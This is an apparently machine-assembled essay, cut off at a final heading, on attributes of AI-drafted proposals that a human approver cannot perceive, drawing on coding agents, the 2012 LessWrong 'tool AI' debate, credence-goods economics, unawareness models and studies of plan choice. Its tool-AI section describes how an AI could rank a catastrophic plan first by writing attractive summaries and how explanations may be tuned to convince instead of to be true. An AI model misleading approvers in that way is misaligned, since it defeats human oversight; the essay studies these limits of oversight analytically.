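# Attributes of AI proposals that a human selector cannot perceive

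## Choosing among AI proposals that can only partly be seen

Many AI systems draft something for a person to approve, such as code, a building design or a letter. Sometimes the system drafts several versions and the person picks one. This can act as a safeguard, because nothing happens until the person agrees, but how well it works depends on what they can tell about the drafts when they choose. Drafts may have side effects, subtle errors or long-run consequences that the person does not notice and so cannot consider when choosing.

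The generator is the AI system that searches for candidates and produces *k* proposals. The selector is the person who compares them and picks one. The selector, a colleague or the AI system itself then carries out the chosen proposal, and the others go unused. When *k* is 1, the selector can only accept or reject the proposal, though rejecting it and asking for another amounts to working through a longer list one item at a time.

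The generator has already filtered its proposals by the time a human selector sees them. A coding system, for example, may try an approach, run it, drop it and start over many times before it shows a result. The selector picks from the short list that remains, without seeing the discarded attempts.

An attribute is any property in which proposals, or their consequences, can differ. Examples are the length of a letter and the heating bill of a proposed building in its tenth year. An attribute is visible if the selector can detect it when choosing, with the time and tools available. Otherwise it is hidden, whether or not anyone meant to conceal it.

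### Choosing among AI outputs in 2026

Programmers who use Cursor face almost exactly this situation. Cursor is a code editor in which AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, write and change software. Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog* describes running up to eight agents in parallel on a single prompt, each in its own isolated copy of the code. According to an answer in the company's forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, the user compares the results and clicks a button to apply the preferred one. In April 2026 the company added a command that gives the same task to several different models and has another agent comment on the results so that the user can pick the best (Cursor, 2026). The user may then get some of their information about the candidates from another AI system.

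Approving a single proposal is probably more common than comparing eight. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Of those who described their agent workflows, 69% used a single agent. Among the technologists surveyed, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, so in most cases a person can still stop a proposal before it takes effect. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which draws on more than 30,000 responses, reports that 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day.

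People can approve an AI proposal without inspecting it closely. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the results, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report. AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed (entered into a project's permanent record), but only 48% always verified AI-written code before committing it. Developers seem aware of this problem. When Stack Overflow (2026) asked how far they trusted AI output, the most common answer, also given by 48%, was that they trusted it when they could easily verify it.

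Outside programming, people have made millions of choices between AI outputs. On LMArena, now called Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. Some of these votes also shape later models. In October 2026, Arena described how it had trained image generators on five million pairwise votes. That July, it had launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as human preference. There would be little reason to do this if voters could reliably tell which of two answers was true.

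### What it means to select on an attribute

A selector selects on an attribute if changing that attribute alone would change the choice. This counterfactual test depends on what the selector would have chosen from a slightly different set of proposals, regardless of the reasons the selector gives.

A little notation makes the consequence plain. Call the proposals *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and let *v*(*x*) stand for everything that the selector detects about proposal *x*, including anything learned from tests or from other people. The selector has nothing else to go on, so the choice is some function *C* of these views:

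*C*(*v*(*x*₁), …, *v*(*x*ₖ))

If we replace one proposal *x* with a twin *x*′ that differs only in a hidden attribute, the selector cannot detect the difference, so *v*(*x*′) equals *v*(*x*). Every input to *C* stays the same, and so does the pick. If the selector's choice is partly random, the probability of each pick stays the same.

The argument does not depend on how clever, careful or well-meaning the selector is. Those qualities can change *C*, how the selector weighs what they can see. They help with a hidden attribute only if they lead the selector to look further before choosing, which changes *v* and makes the attribute visible.

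Suppose a developer who runs a web shop needs a way for customers to reset forgotten passwords. An AI system writes eight patches (sets of changes to existing code), and all eight pass the shop's tests. The developer reads them, finds them all clear, and takes the third because it is the shortest. That patch creates reset links using an outside library, which is ready-made code written by someone else. With this library, a stranger could guess the next link. Her tests miss the flaw because they check that a link arrives by email, works once and expires after an hour, but not whether it can be guessed.

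Suppose the library had been sound and nothing else had changed. The third patch would have had the same text, passed the same tests and still been the shortest, so she would still have picked it. Her choice therefore did not select on security, although she cares a great deal about security and would have rejected the patch at once had she known the library was unsound.

She did select for passing the tests. All eight patches passed, so she couldn't use the tests to tell them apart, but she would have chosen another patch if the third had failed. An attribute can be a basis for a choice even when every proposal has it.

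The condition that everything else stays the same also matters. If the flawed library had also made the page slow to load, she might have rejected the patch and avoided the flaw, but only because of the speed. She would have missed the same flaw in a fast patch.

A visible attribute affects the choice only if the selector values it. The developer can see that the fifth patch spells "cancelled" with two l's, but she does not care. A hidden attribute does not affect the choice even if somebody values it, because the selector cannot tell which proposals have it.

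A person choosing among AI proposals can select only for attributes they can detect. This follows from the definition, as the argument with the twin proposals shows. The AI's search can determine the other attributes. For example, whether the third patch relied on a sound library depended on which libraries the generator tends to use, which the developer did not control. But the person's choice can also affect hidden attributes, because selecting for a visible attribute can shift a hidden one that tends to occur with it.

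### The 2012 exchange over "tool AI"

An early public argument over what a person's choice contributes concerned a proposal to make very capable AI safe by limiting it to suggestions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected a distinction between tools and agents. In his account, both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed body of data (Karnofsky, 2012). An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions, and leaves the decision to the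 user.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one for the user to "consider, use and export or discard as I wish". Such a program has no overall goal that it could advance by tricking the user. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software worked this way, and that wherever programmers could separate scoring actions from carrying them out, they could leave out the second step. People could then examine a highly capable tool's reasoning and predictions without fear that it was deliberately misleading them.

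The qualification "on purpose" matters because Karnofsky ruled out only trickery. He allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question and so rank the wrong option first. An attribute can also be hidden without trickery. No one set out to deceive the developer with the web shop, and a generator with no motives could have given her the same patch. Removing the motive to deceive therefore removes only one of the ways bad hidden attributes get into proposals.

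Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied later that year. He wrote that any hard problem has far too many possible plans to examine, so a planning system has to rely on shortcuts, and the plan it arrives at reflects both the goal and the sorts of answer its methods can easily produce. This comes close to the claim that the AI's search determines whatever the person does not. He also doubted that displaying a plan was a minor final step. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, which no player can read. Yudkowsky added that he had tried to work out precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had not got very far.

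Stuart Armstrong, also writing on LessWrong, worked through the suggestion in more detail. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. In the favorable case, it returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases, and people choose the second. He thought it more likely that the tool would return a long list, with hundreds of variations on killing everybody and perhaps no acceptable plan to choose. He still considered such a list useful, because people could see that the system had misunderstood them and adjust it.

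He thought the form of real plans posed a greater difficulty. An efficient plan would consist of steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no label saying "kill all humans". People would depend on the tool's own summary to learn where the steps led. If the tool scores its summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, a catastrophic plan with an attractive summary can rank first. Having the tool list several summaries for people to choose from does not solve this, because people do not know what plans the summaries describe. In the terms used here, the summary is most of *v*(*x*), and the generator writes it.

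Armstrong did find one advantage in keeping people involved, which is that they will stop carrying out a plan if its early steps are visibly terrible. A tool that looks for plans which will succeed must therefore avoid plans that people would abandon halfway. He was wary even of this, because the plans nobody wants to stop include both good ones and ones whose harm shows too late. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

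A commenter on the post objected that Armstrong had simply assumed the tool's reasoning would be opaque. The commenter argued that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and that weaker AI systems might monitor stronger ones for people. Another commenter replied that most of the better-performing methods were already hard to interpret. Neither disputed that the value of the human's choice depended on how much the human could see.

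Someone who understood everything that mattered about a plan would face no important hidden attributes and could reject whatever was bad. This supports the opposing view, which still comes up in discussions of AI safety, that a person has nothing to fear from a plan they see and understand before it runs. It is unclear, however, how often anyone understands that much. The developer saw the whole third patch and understood every line, but she didn't know a fact about the library it relied on, and nothing in front of her showed that a fact was missing.

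Even people who like the idea of choosing among plans acknowledge this problem. Eli, a commenter in a later discussion, sketched a system that would generate hundreds to millions of plans and rank them with a model of the user's preferences. The user could then explore a simulation of each top plan on any timescale, with explanations simple enough for a child. Eli's list of remaining risks included plans that seem to have only good consequences but are morally catastrophic in a way people fail to recognize. Eli also suggested preferring reversible plans.

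## What makes an attribute imperceptible to the person choosing

The developer with the web shop could not tell that the third patch used an unsound library. A colleague who had read about the flaw would have recognized the library's name at once. The developer might have found the flaw with a free afternoon, or with a scanner that checks libraries against a list of known flaws. The patch is the same in each case, so whether the flaw is perceptible depends on who looks at the patch, for how long and with what tools.

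*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a paper on the economics of expert services, repeats the common advice that car owners should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows any customer that the mechanic changed something, and a customer who knows engines can also see whether the part was broken. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but we would also expect this gap if surgeons suggest fewer doubtful operations to people who can judge them.

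Visibility comes in degrees. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to show the developer the flawed third patch or its sound twin, along with the other seven. Someone who knows everything she takes in then guesses which version she saw. Let *p* be the highest rate of correct guesses anyone could achieve. If *p* is 50%, the flaw is completely hidden from her, and if *p* is 100%, it is completely visible. If *p* is in between, there may be faint signs of the flaw, such as an unfamiliar library name.

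This number, *p*, limits how much the flaw can affect her choice. Let Δ be the drop in the probability that she picks the patch when we replace the sound twin with the flawed one. Someone who guessed "sound" whenever she picked the patch, and "flawed" otherwise, would be right with probability ½ + Δ/2. That cannot exceed *p*, so Δ is at most 2*p* − 1. If the best guesser is right 60% of the time, the flaw can lower the patch's chances of being picked by at most 20 percentage points, however much she cares about security.

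### Qualities that buyers can judge before use, after use or hardly at all

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase". Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, find all three in a restaurant meal. The customer can read the price on the menu and judge the taste by eating, but never learns whether the ingredients were organic. The terms are therefore simpler to apply to attributes than to whole products, as *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommended for search and experience.

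Robot vacuum cleaners had an unpleasant experience quality that came to light only once they were in use in Asia. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, recount how one in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. A trial can sometimes reveal such a quality before the choice. Cursor's isolated copies, for example, let a programmer run each candidate before applying one. But a trial shows only what happens under its own conditions, so testing the vacuum on a floor with nobody asleep on it would not have revealed this problem.

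The security of the reset links is closer to a credence quality. The shop could run for years with guessable links, and the developer would see no difference unless someone attacked and she found out. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software as a prime example of a credence good, along with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

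Economists use the term for two situations. In the first, customers can tell that their problem is gone but not whether they needed so large a remedy. A car runs whether the mechanic adjusts the engine or needlessly replaces it. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. AI-written code can raise both problems. A patch might speed up a page by adding a storage system that the shop never needed, and the developer would notice only that the page was fast. The guessable links are an example of the second situation.

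The difference between experience and credence qualities affects later choices. A developer who gets confusing pages from one generator will hear complaints and can switch to another, but guessable links may never produce a complaint. Asking earlier customers about a credence quality does not help much either, because they could not judge it themselves. Lantzy and colleagues examined 158 Yelp reviews and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. In an experiment, people also found claims about credence qualities less believable than claims about experience qualities.

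### Proposals that the selector misreads or that leave something out

Sometimes a proposal contains everything the selector needs, but they lack the knowledge to interpret it. If a patch contains its own encryption routine, the developer can read every line and still not know whether the mathematics is sound. A cryptographer might be able to tell in a minute, although even a cryptographer could miss some flaws because finding them would take an impractical amount of computation.

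Saisubramanian and colleagues make a related distinction for robots. A robot's sensors may detect a scratch it has made on a wall, but the robot may keep making scratches if its model doesn't mark them as undesirable. The developer likewise saw the library's name but didn't recognize it as a defect.

Omissions are harder to notice because there is nothing to read. Suppose another patch doesn't limit how many reset emails a stranger can request, so a prankster can flood a customer's inbox. Every line of the patch is correct, so the developer can see the problem only by expecting a limit and noticing that there isn't one. AI reviewers can miss such gaps too.

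Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a failure of this kind with a story adapted from Sherlock Holmes. If a human intruder enters the house, the dog barks, and if a strange dog enters, the cat howls. One night neither animal makes a sound, and Holmes concludes that nobody came in. Watson hears the same silence but still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody may have entered. He would have understood a bark, but it does not occur to him that the dog would have barked at a human intruder.

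### Attributes that the selector has never thought of

Economic theories of credence goods assume that buyers know which qualities they cannot judge. According to Lantzy and colleagues, this assumption seems to be untested, and it is often doubtful for AI proposals. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of conception. A developer who wonders whether a library is sound lacks information and can look it up, but one who has never heard that reset links can be guessable does not know to check for that.

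Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. It would be odd to say this person knows that they don't know about the regulations. Yet the usual economic models of knowledge have trouble representing such a person.

The usual model starts with a set *S* of states, which together cover every way the world might be. An event *E* is a set of states. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the person knows that *E* has occurred, and *U*(*E*) is the set in which the person is unaware of *E*. The symbol ¬ means "not". The result needs four conditions:

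- Someone unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they don't know it.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event *E*.
- Someone unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Everybody always knows *S*, meaning that one of the states on the full list is the true one.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they rule out unawareness altogether. Schipper gives the proof in one line:

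*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(*S*) = ∅

Suppose a person is unaware of *E*. By the third condition, they are also unaware of being unaware of *E*. The first condition then implies that they do not know that they do not know they are unaware of *E*. But by the second condition, "they do not know they are unaware of *E*" is true in every state, so it is the same event as *S*, which they know by the fourth condition. This is a contradiction, so under these conditions nobody can be unaware of anything.

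The model fails because the person in it has the complete list of possibilities. In later models, each person has a shorter list. In Schipper's example, shares in a firm are worth $100 each. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a possible buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, so each reasons with a set of states that omits it. Schipper also describes a model that represents people by the questions they have in mind. The developer never asks whether anyone can guess the link, so she does not notice that the question is open.

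Theorists disagree about what the 1998 result proves. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that there is no reason to think the usual models cannot represent two of them. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) disputes part of the first condition, namely that an unaware person cannot know that they don't know. This disagreement is about how to describe unawareness mathematically, so it doesn't change the example of the house owner who is surprised about the driveway.

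In practice, the second condition means that a selector cannot order a check for a specific problem that has never occurred to them. They can still know in general that they have probably overlooked something, and can ask other people what questions to raise.

### What the AI system could report

The generator may contain information that the selector lacks. In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking. People can compare its predictions with what Alice says, but if it reported her thoughts, they would have nothing to compare the report with.

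Christiano defined accessible information through two mechanisms. The first is direct checking, which makes a claim accessible if people can check it themselves using other accessible information. The second is transfer, which makes information accessible if the simplest model that provides some other piece of accessible information also provides it. For instance, a model that has learned to predict the next day may also predict the next month. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms, and all other information is inaccessible. Christiano noted that checking is a matter of degree, but for simplicity he asked only whether people could test something even once while training the model.

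*Introduction to inaccessible information* uses weather forecasting as an example of transfer. People who trust a short-term forecasting model might extend it to test another model's long-range hurricane forecast. Christiano called such transfer "kind of dicey". One reason is that a model trained to give explanations may learn to give whichever ones people find convincing, even if they are wrong.

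A commenter asked why the output of the simplest model should count as accessible, since that model might mislead people on the questions they could not check. Christiano replied that he meant only correct transfer. A model that outputs 100 kilograms for Neptune's weight has not made that weight accessible. The commenter answered that people who cannot tell correct from incorrect transfer have no reason to trust either.

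I think both were right, about different things.

Suppose the generator uses a note on each patch to report whether its libraries are sound, and the developer rejects any patch with an unfavorable note. If the notes are accurate, swapping a sound library for an unsound one changes the note and therefore her choice, so she is selecting on soundness even if she has no good grounds for believing the notes. If the notes are always favorable, she is not selecting on soundness. As long as she has seen only favorable notes, she cannot tell whether they are accurate or would be favorable regardless.

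Some information may not fit into human concepts. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Alice's cough is caused by a kind of tiny machine that people have no concept of, and the model answers only that she is sick. A commenter remarked that in such cases "we can't name what it is we're missing". This is also unawareness, except that the AI system has the missing concept. According to the article, Christiano thinks people may be able to do without the concept if they can still judge the consequences for humans.

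### Influence that the selector does not recognize

A selector may be unable to name an attribute that affects their choice. Suppose each of the eight patches comes with a short explanation, and the third patch's explanation is especially fluent, or easy to read. The developer may feel good about that patch and attribute the feeling to the quality of the code. If she would have picked another patch had the same explanation been clumsily worded, she selected on fluency, even though she would sincerely deny it.

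A selector's explanation of her choice cannot establish whether the wording influenced it, because she can report only what she recognized. A better test is to vary the wording over many choices while keeping everything else the same, and see whether her picks change.

The argument with the twin proposals therefore works only if *v*(*x*) includes everything about a proposal that influences the selector's choice, whether or not they could report it. The length of the third patch influenced her choice, and she can say so, but the fluency of its explanation influenced her without her knowing. The guessable links had no influence on her choice, and only attributes of that kind are beyond selection.

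Unrecognized influence can also be useful. An experienced programmer may feel uneasy about some code without being able to say why. If code that makes them uneasy tends to be flawed, they will tend to reject code with flaws they could not have listed.

### Consequences in the distant future

A selector cannot perceive a proposal's effects decades from now because they have not happened yet. Some can still be predicted. A building's insulation, for example, gives a fair idea of its future heating bills. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we cannot foresee most such effects. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, retells Lenman's example of a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Anything that changes who has children, or when, changes who is born,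 and those people go on to change more. Lenman concluded that an act that looks good is about as likely as not to have overwhelmingly bad consequences in the far future.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees about actual outcomes. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, enough to change which children they conceive. We can't count on the good and bad effects canceling out. If each of *n* independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of *n*.

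But Greaves argues that this need not trouble someone who chooses by expected value. We have no more reason to expect a distant disaster from helping the lady than from walking past her. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. Lenman objected that treating possibilities as equally likely for lack of evidence can produce contradictions. For example, if someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, we could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, or a much smaller probability, because red is one of many colors. Greaves considers this a much smaller problem than Lenman did.

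Greaves does see a problem in what she calls complex cluelessness, where this appeal to equal probabilities does not apply. An example might be choosing between two city plans when there is serious but conflicting evidence about how each would affect the city in fifty years. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

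In simple cases, we can also apply the twin test to the generator. Choosing the third patch over the fifth will keep some customers at their screens a few seconds longer, which may eventually change who is born. If nothing the search responds to is linked to those effects, it would have produced the same patches whatever the effects were going to be. The patch is one of their causes, but neither the person nor the generator steered them. They are a matter of chance, and therefore an exception to the idea that the AI's search determines whatever the person's choice does not.

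Shiller suggests that many such effects also fade, as a card's original place in a deck stops mattering after a fair shuffle. If the world contains genuine chance, an act leaves open a vast number of possible futures. The futures that remain after one routine act should resemble those that remain after another, much as two large random samples from the same population resemble each other. The argument depends on chance events being very common, and Shiller grants that it is unclear whether any exist. It also covers only acts whose remaining futures look like a random sample, which might exclude a plan that a search picked for its distant effects.

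A generator can shape the future without predicting it. If it uses the same library in every shop it works on, thousands of shops may come to depend on the few volunteers who maintain that library. This dependence would result from the generator's consistent choice of library rather than from chance.

In the complex cases, an AI system might forecast better than the selector and rank city plans by their effects in fifty years. The selector would see the plans and perhaps the forecasts, but could not wait that long to check them. Such predictions could become accessible only through transfer from shorter forecasts, and Christiano said he did not know whether that would work. If the forecasts are good and the selector cannot judge them, the search can steer effects that are beyond the selector's control.

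## Attributes that go unperceived and attributes that are not valued

Neither the spelling in the fifth patch nor the guessable links in the third affected the developer's choice. She did not care about the spelling, and she never noticed the links. Whether she perceives an attribute is separate from whether she values it, so there are four combinations. Here, she values an attribute if it would count for or against a patch once she knew about it and understood its consequences.

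| | She values it | She does not value it |
|---|---|---|
| She perceives it | Whether the patch passes her tests | The spelling of "cancelled" in the fifth patch |
| She does not perceive it | Whether a stranger can guess the reset links | The order in which the library's authors wrote its functions |

She chooses by attributes like the one in the upper left cell. The third patch's fluent explanation does not fit the table neatly, because it swayed her even though she would not count it in the patch's favor if someone pointed it out.

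### Why the choice does not reveal the reason

A second developer might not mind guessable links, perhaps because her shop closes next week. Given the same eight patches, she also picks the third. An onlooker who sees both developers pick an insecure patch cannot tell which of them cares about security. Watching them make more choices does not help as long as neither can detect the flaw.

The ambiguity remains even when the developer can faintly perceive the flaw. Suppose she gives each patch a score and picks the highest. The score includes *w* times her estimate of the patch's security, and that estimate rises by *r* points on average when real security rises by one point. A one-point rise in real security then raises the score by *w* × *r* on average. Someone who knew how secure every patch was could estimate this product from thousands of her picks, but not *w* and *r* separately. A developer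 who cares a lot and notices little (*w* = 10, *r* = 0.1) responds to security about as much as one who cares a little and notices everything (*w* = 1, *r* = 1). For the same reason, people still argue about whether some investors before the 2008 financial crisis did not notice the risks they bought or did not care about them.

### Asking what the selector would have done if told

The obvious way to separate the two explanations is to tell the selector about the attribute and see whether the choice changes. For the developer, that means telling her whether a stranger could guess each patch's links, changing nothing else, and letting her choose again. If she drops the third patch, she valued security and had missed the flaw. If she keeps it, she either already knew or did not care enough to give up the shorter code. She also needs the option of rejecting all eight, because if every patch used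 the flawed library, learning about the flaw would give her no reason to switch from one to another, even if she valued security.

One problem with this disclosure test is that telling people about an attribute can create the preference the test was supposed to uncover. If a colleague makes a point of warning her about the spelling in the fifth patch, she may conclude that spelling matters and avoid the patch. It probably helps to mention several facts in the same flat tone, including some trivial ones, and see which ones change her choice.

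People may also value something only after thinking about it. Suppose one patch keeps every customer's old addresses forever. The developer is told this and doesn't mind. A week later, having thought about what a thief could do with the addresses, she wants them deleted. Her change of mind moves the attribute from the right-hand column of the table to the left, and it is not obvious how long we should wait before taking an answer as final.

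A selector's values also partly determine what she perceives. A developer who cares a lot about security runs a scanner, but one who cares only a little doesn't. The second developer might well change her choice if someone told her about a flaw, but she wouldn't spend an afternoon looking for it.

Finally, whether an attribute is valued depends on whom we ask. If a stranger takes over accounts at the shop, the customers suffer most. A developer who knows about the guessable links and installs the patch anyway has perceived the harm, so the test would show that she does not value the customers' security enough to act on it, although the customers would have chosen differently.

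### The dispute over single-hose air conditioners

A long argument on LessWrong in 2022 depended on this test. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had complained that the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with one hose, had a serious flaw that most buyers did not notice. A one-hose unit takes in air from the room, pumps heat from one part of that air to the other, and blows the hot part out of the window. Warm outdoor air then seeps into the house through gaps to replace it. A two-hose unit draws in outdoor air, heats it and sends it back out, so it does not pull warm air into the house.

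In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth claims that buyers who recognized the problem with single-hose air conditioners would not plausibly choose one just to avoid the fairly low cost of a second hose. He thought the world was full of faults that persist because few people notice them, and that fatal problems with AI might persist in the same way. He admitted that he had picked a favorable example, so being right about it would be only weak support for his view, while being wrong would count against it.

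Several commenters disagreed with Wentworth. Paul Christiano estimated that using one hose reduced efficiency by 25 to 30%. He pointed to official ratings and to a product review that had found little difference between one-hose and two-hose units. Wentworth replied that the reviewers had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit. He also found that the ratings gave 80% of their weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air. Others argued that one-hose units were cheaper, easier to set up and good enough.

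To settle the physical question, Wentworth planned to run his own one-hose unit with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would widen the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%, and his median guess was that the gap would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33 to 43%.

Both were too high. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that with the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a 10% gain. With the fan on high, the differences were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a 19% gain.

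But the room had been 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the unit off, perhaps because the neighboring rooms were cool or because the building warmed up slowly. The air conditioner therefore caused only part of the gap. Wentworth reanalyzed the data, comparing each run with the indoor temperature when the unit was off. By this measure, with the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance.

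The experimenter did the run with the unit off in the evening, when it was cooler outside. A commenter who allowed for this got an advantage of about 60% with the fan on high and 30% with it on low. Another pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in temperature, so each run should have lasted longer than that. After correcting his own estimate several times, Christiano guessed that one-hose units lose 35 to 40% of their efficiency. The experiment left the size of the effect quite uncertain.

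Even a flawless measurement would have shown only how large the unnoticed attribute was, not what buyers would do if they knew about it. Wentworth tried to infer the second from the first with arithmetic. A spare hose costs about $20 and the unit $300 to $500, so he thought the hose would clearly be worth buying unless the improvement was well below 30%. Commenters disputed both the cost and the benefit. One said that a second hose also requires separate ducts inside the machine and another fan, makes more noise and takes up more room in the window. Another calculated that one hose had already cooled the room to about 66°F, colder than he would want it, and asked why anyone should pay for more cooling.

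The scarcity of two-hose models fits both explanations, so an onlooker has the same problem here as with the two developers. A commenter in the Netherlands found that 3 of the 694 portable air conditioners at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. He took this as strong evidence that the market gives buyers what they need, since the Dutch use air conditioning only a few days a year. An energy-efficiency specialist replied that a small two-hose unit would probably give even those buyers more cooling per dollar, and suspected that they did not realize it.

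Two buyers in the discussion came closer to answering the question. One knew about two-hose units but bought a one-hose unit. It was cheaper, so he could afford it sooner, and he had only one hose to reconnect each time he moved it. Apparent experts had said it would work. He also wanted something he could get at once because the day was hot. Telling him about the inefficiency would not have changed his decision.

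The other buyer had paid extra for a quiet window unit and assumed that the claims about its efficiency were exaggerated. It saved more than $15 a month, and the buyer wrote that efficiency would have been a priority had the savings been clear. Because the seller had disclosed the unit's efficiency, anyone who treated the advertisement as a disclosure test would have wrongly concluded that this buyer did not care about it.

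Shoppers can now read about the drawback before they buy. The product-testing site RTINGS notes in its *SereneLife SLPAC8 Air Conditioner Review* (2025) that having a single hose makes the unit cool less efficiently. But its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* describes a two-hose model whose advantage exists "in theory" and proved disappointing, so shoppers can't learn very much from the number of hoses alone.

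A better experiment would offer shoppers the same machine with one hose or two, at a realistic price difference, and tell a random half of them how much the second hose helps. If the informed half bought the second hose much more often, Wentworth would have a good case. Even then, some informed shoppers might want it only because the seller had mentioned it.

### Whether people prefer the AI-written plans that help them

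Researchers studying AI proposals can avoid the problem by fixing in advance what the selector is supposed to want. Balepur, Shu and colleagues did this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), with 126 people and 300 multi-step questions in math and trivia. For each question, a language model wrote two step-by-step plans that did not give away the answer. Participants saw both and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then followed one of the two plans, chosen at random, with a calculator or a web search to help. The most accurate and fastest participants won an extra $50. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

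Someone who picks the worse plan here has probably misjudged it, because the instructions and the prize both favor accuracy and speed. A participant could still have let another preference influence the choice, but had little reason to.

To decide which plan was more helpful, the researchers had to allow for the fact that some participants were simply better at such questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form, the probability that person *j* answers correctly with plan *i* is

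1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the person's skill, βᵢ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γᵢ is how sharply the result depends on skill. A similar formula covers the time people took to reach correct answers. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful.

The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. With about 150 questions in each subject, neither figure clearly differs from the 50% expected by chance. Automated judges did little better. GPT-4o correctly predicted which plan would help people more 58.7% of the time in math and 56.3% in trivia. Six reward models, which AI developers use to score outputs as people would, did no better than 60%. The best predictor was whether a GPT-4o agent succeeded when it used the plan, and its highest accuracy was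 62.7%, in trivia.

Some of this disagreement must come from measurement error. Each plan got only about seven attempts, so the researchers will sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that does not depend on those labels. They assigned plans at random, and people were about as accurate and as fast with plans they had preferred as with plans they had not. So people weren't choosing plans that suited them personally but not the average participant.

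Most pairs of plans may have differed too little to matter, but some differed a lot. The two plans for one trivia question differed in an experience quality. The question asked which country originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. People preferred the plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

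In other cases the wording of the plan misled participants. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Five of them searched for the phrase and landed on *John Carter*, a flop. Overall, participants tended to prefer shorter plans, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Brevity did help with trivia, but none of the measured features predicted which math plans would help.

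The plans came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and the tasks were short puzzles with definite answers. People may judge plans for their own work better because they know the setting, or worse because nobody checks the result within three minutes. The researchers warn against giving people only what measurably helps them, which they call an "eat your veggies" effect. Outside the experiment, someone may knowingly choose a slower plan because it is more pleasant to follow, which would be a preference rather than a mistake.

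### Attributes that sellers hide although they could reveal them

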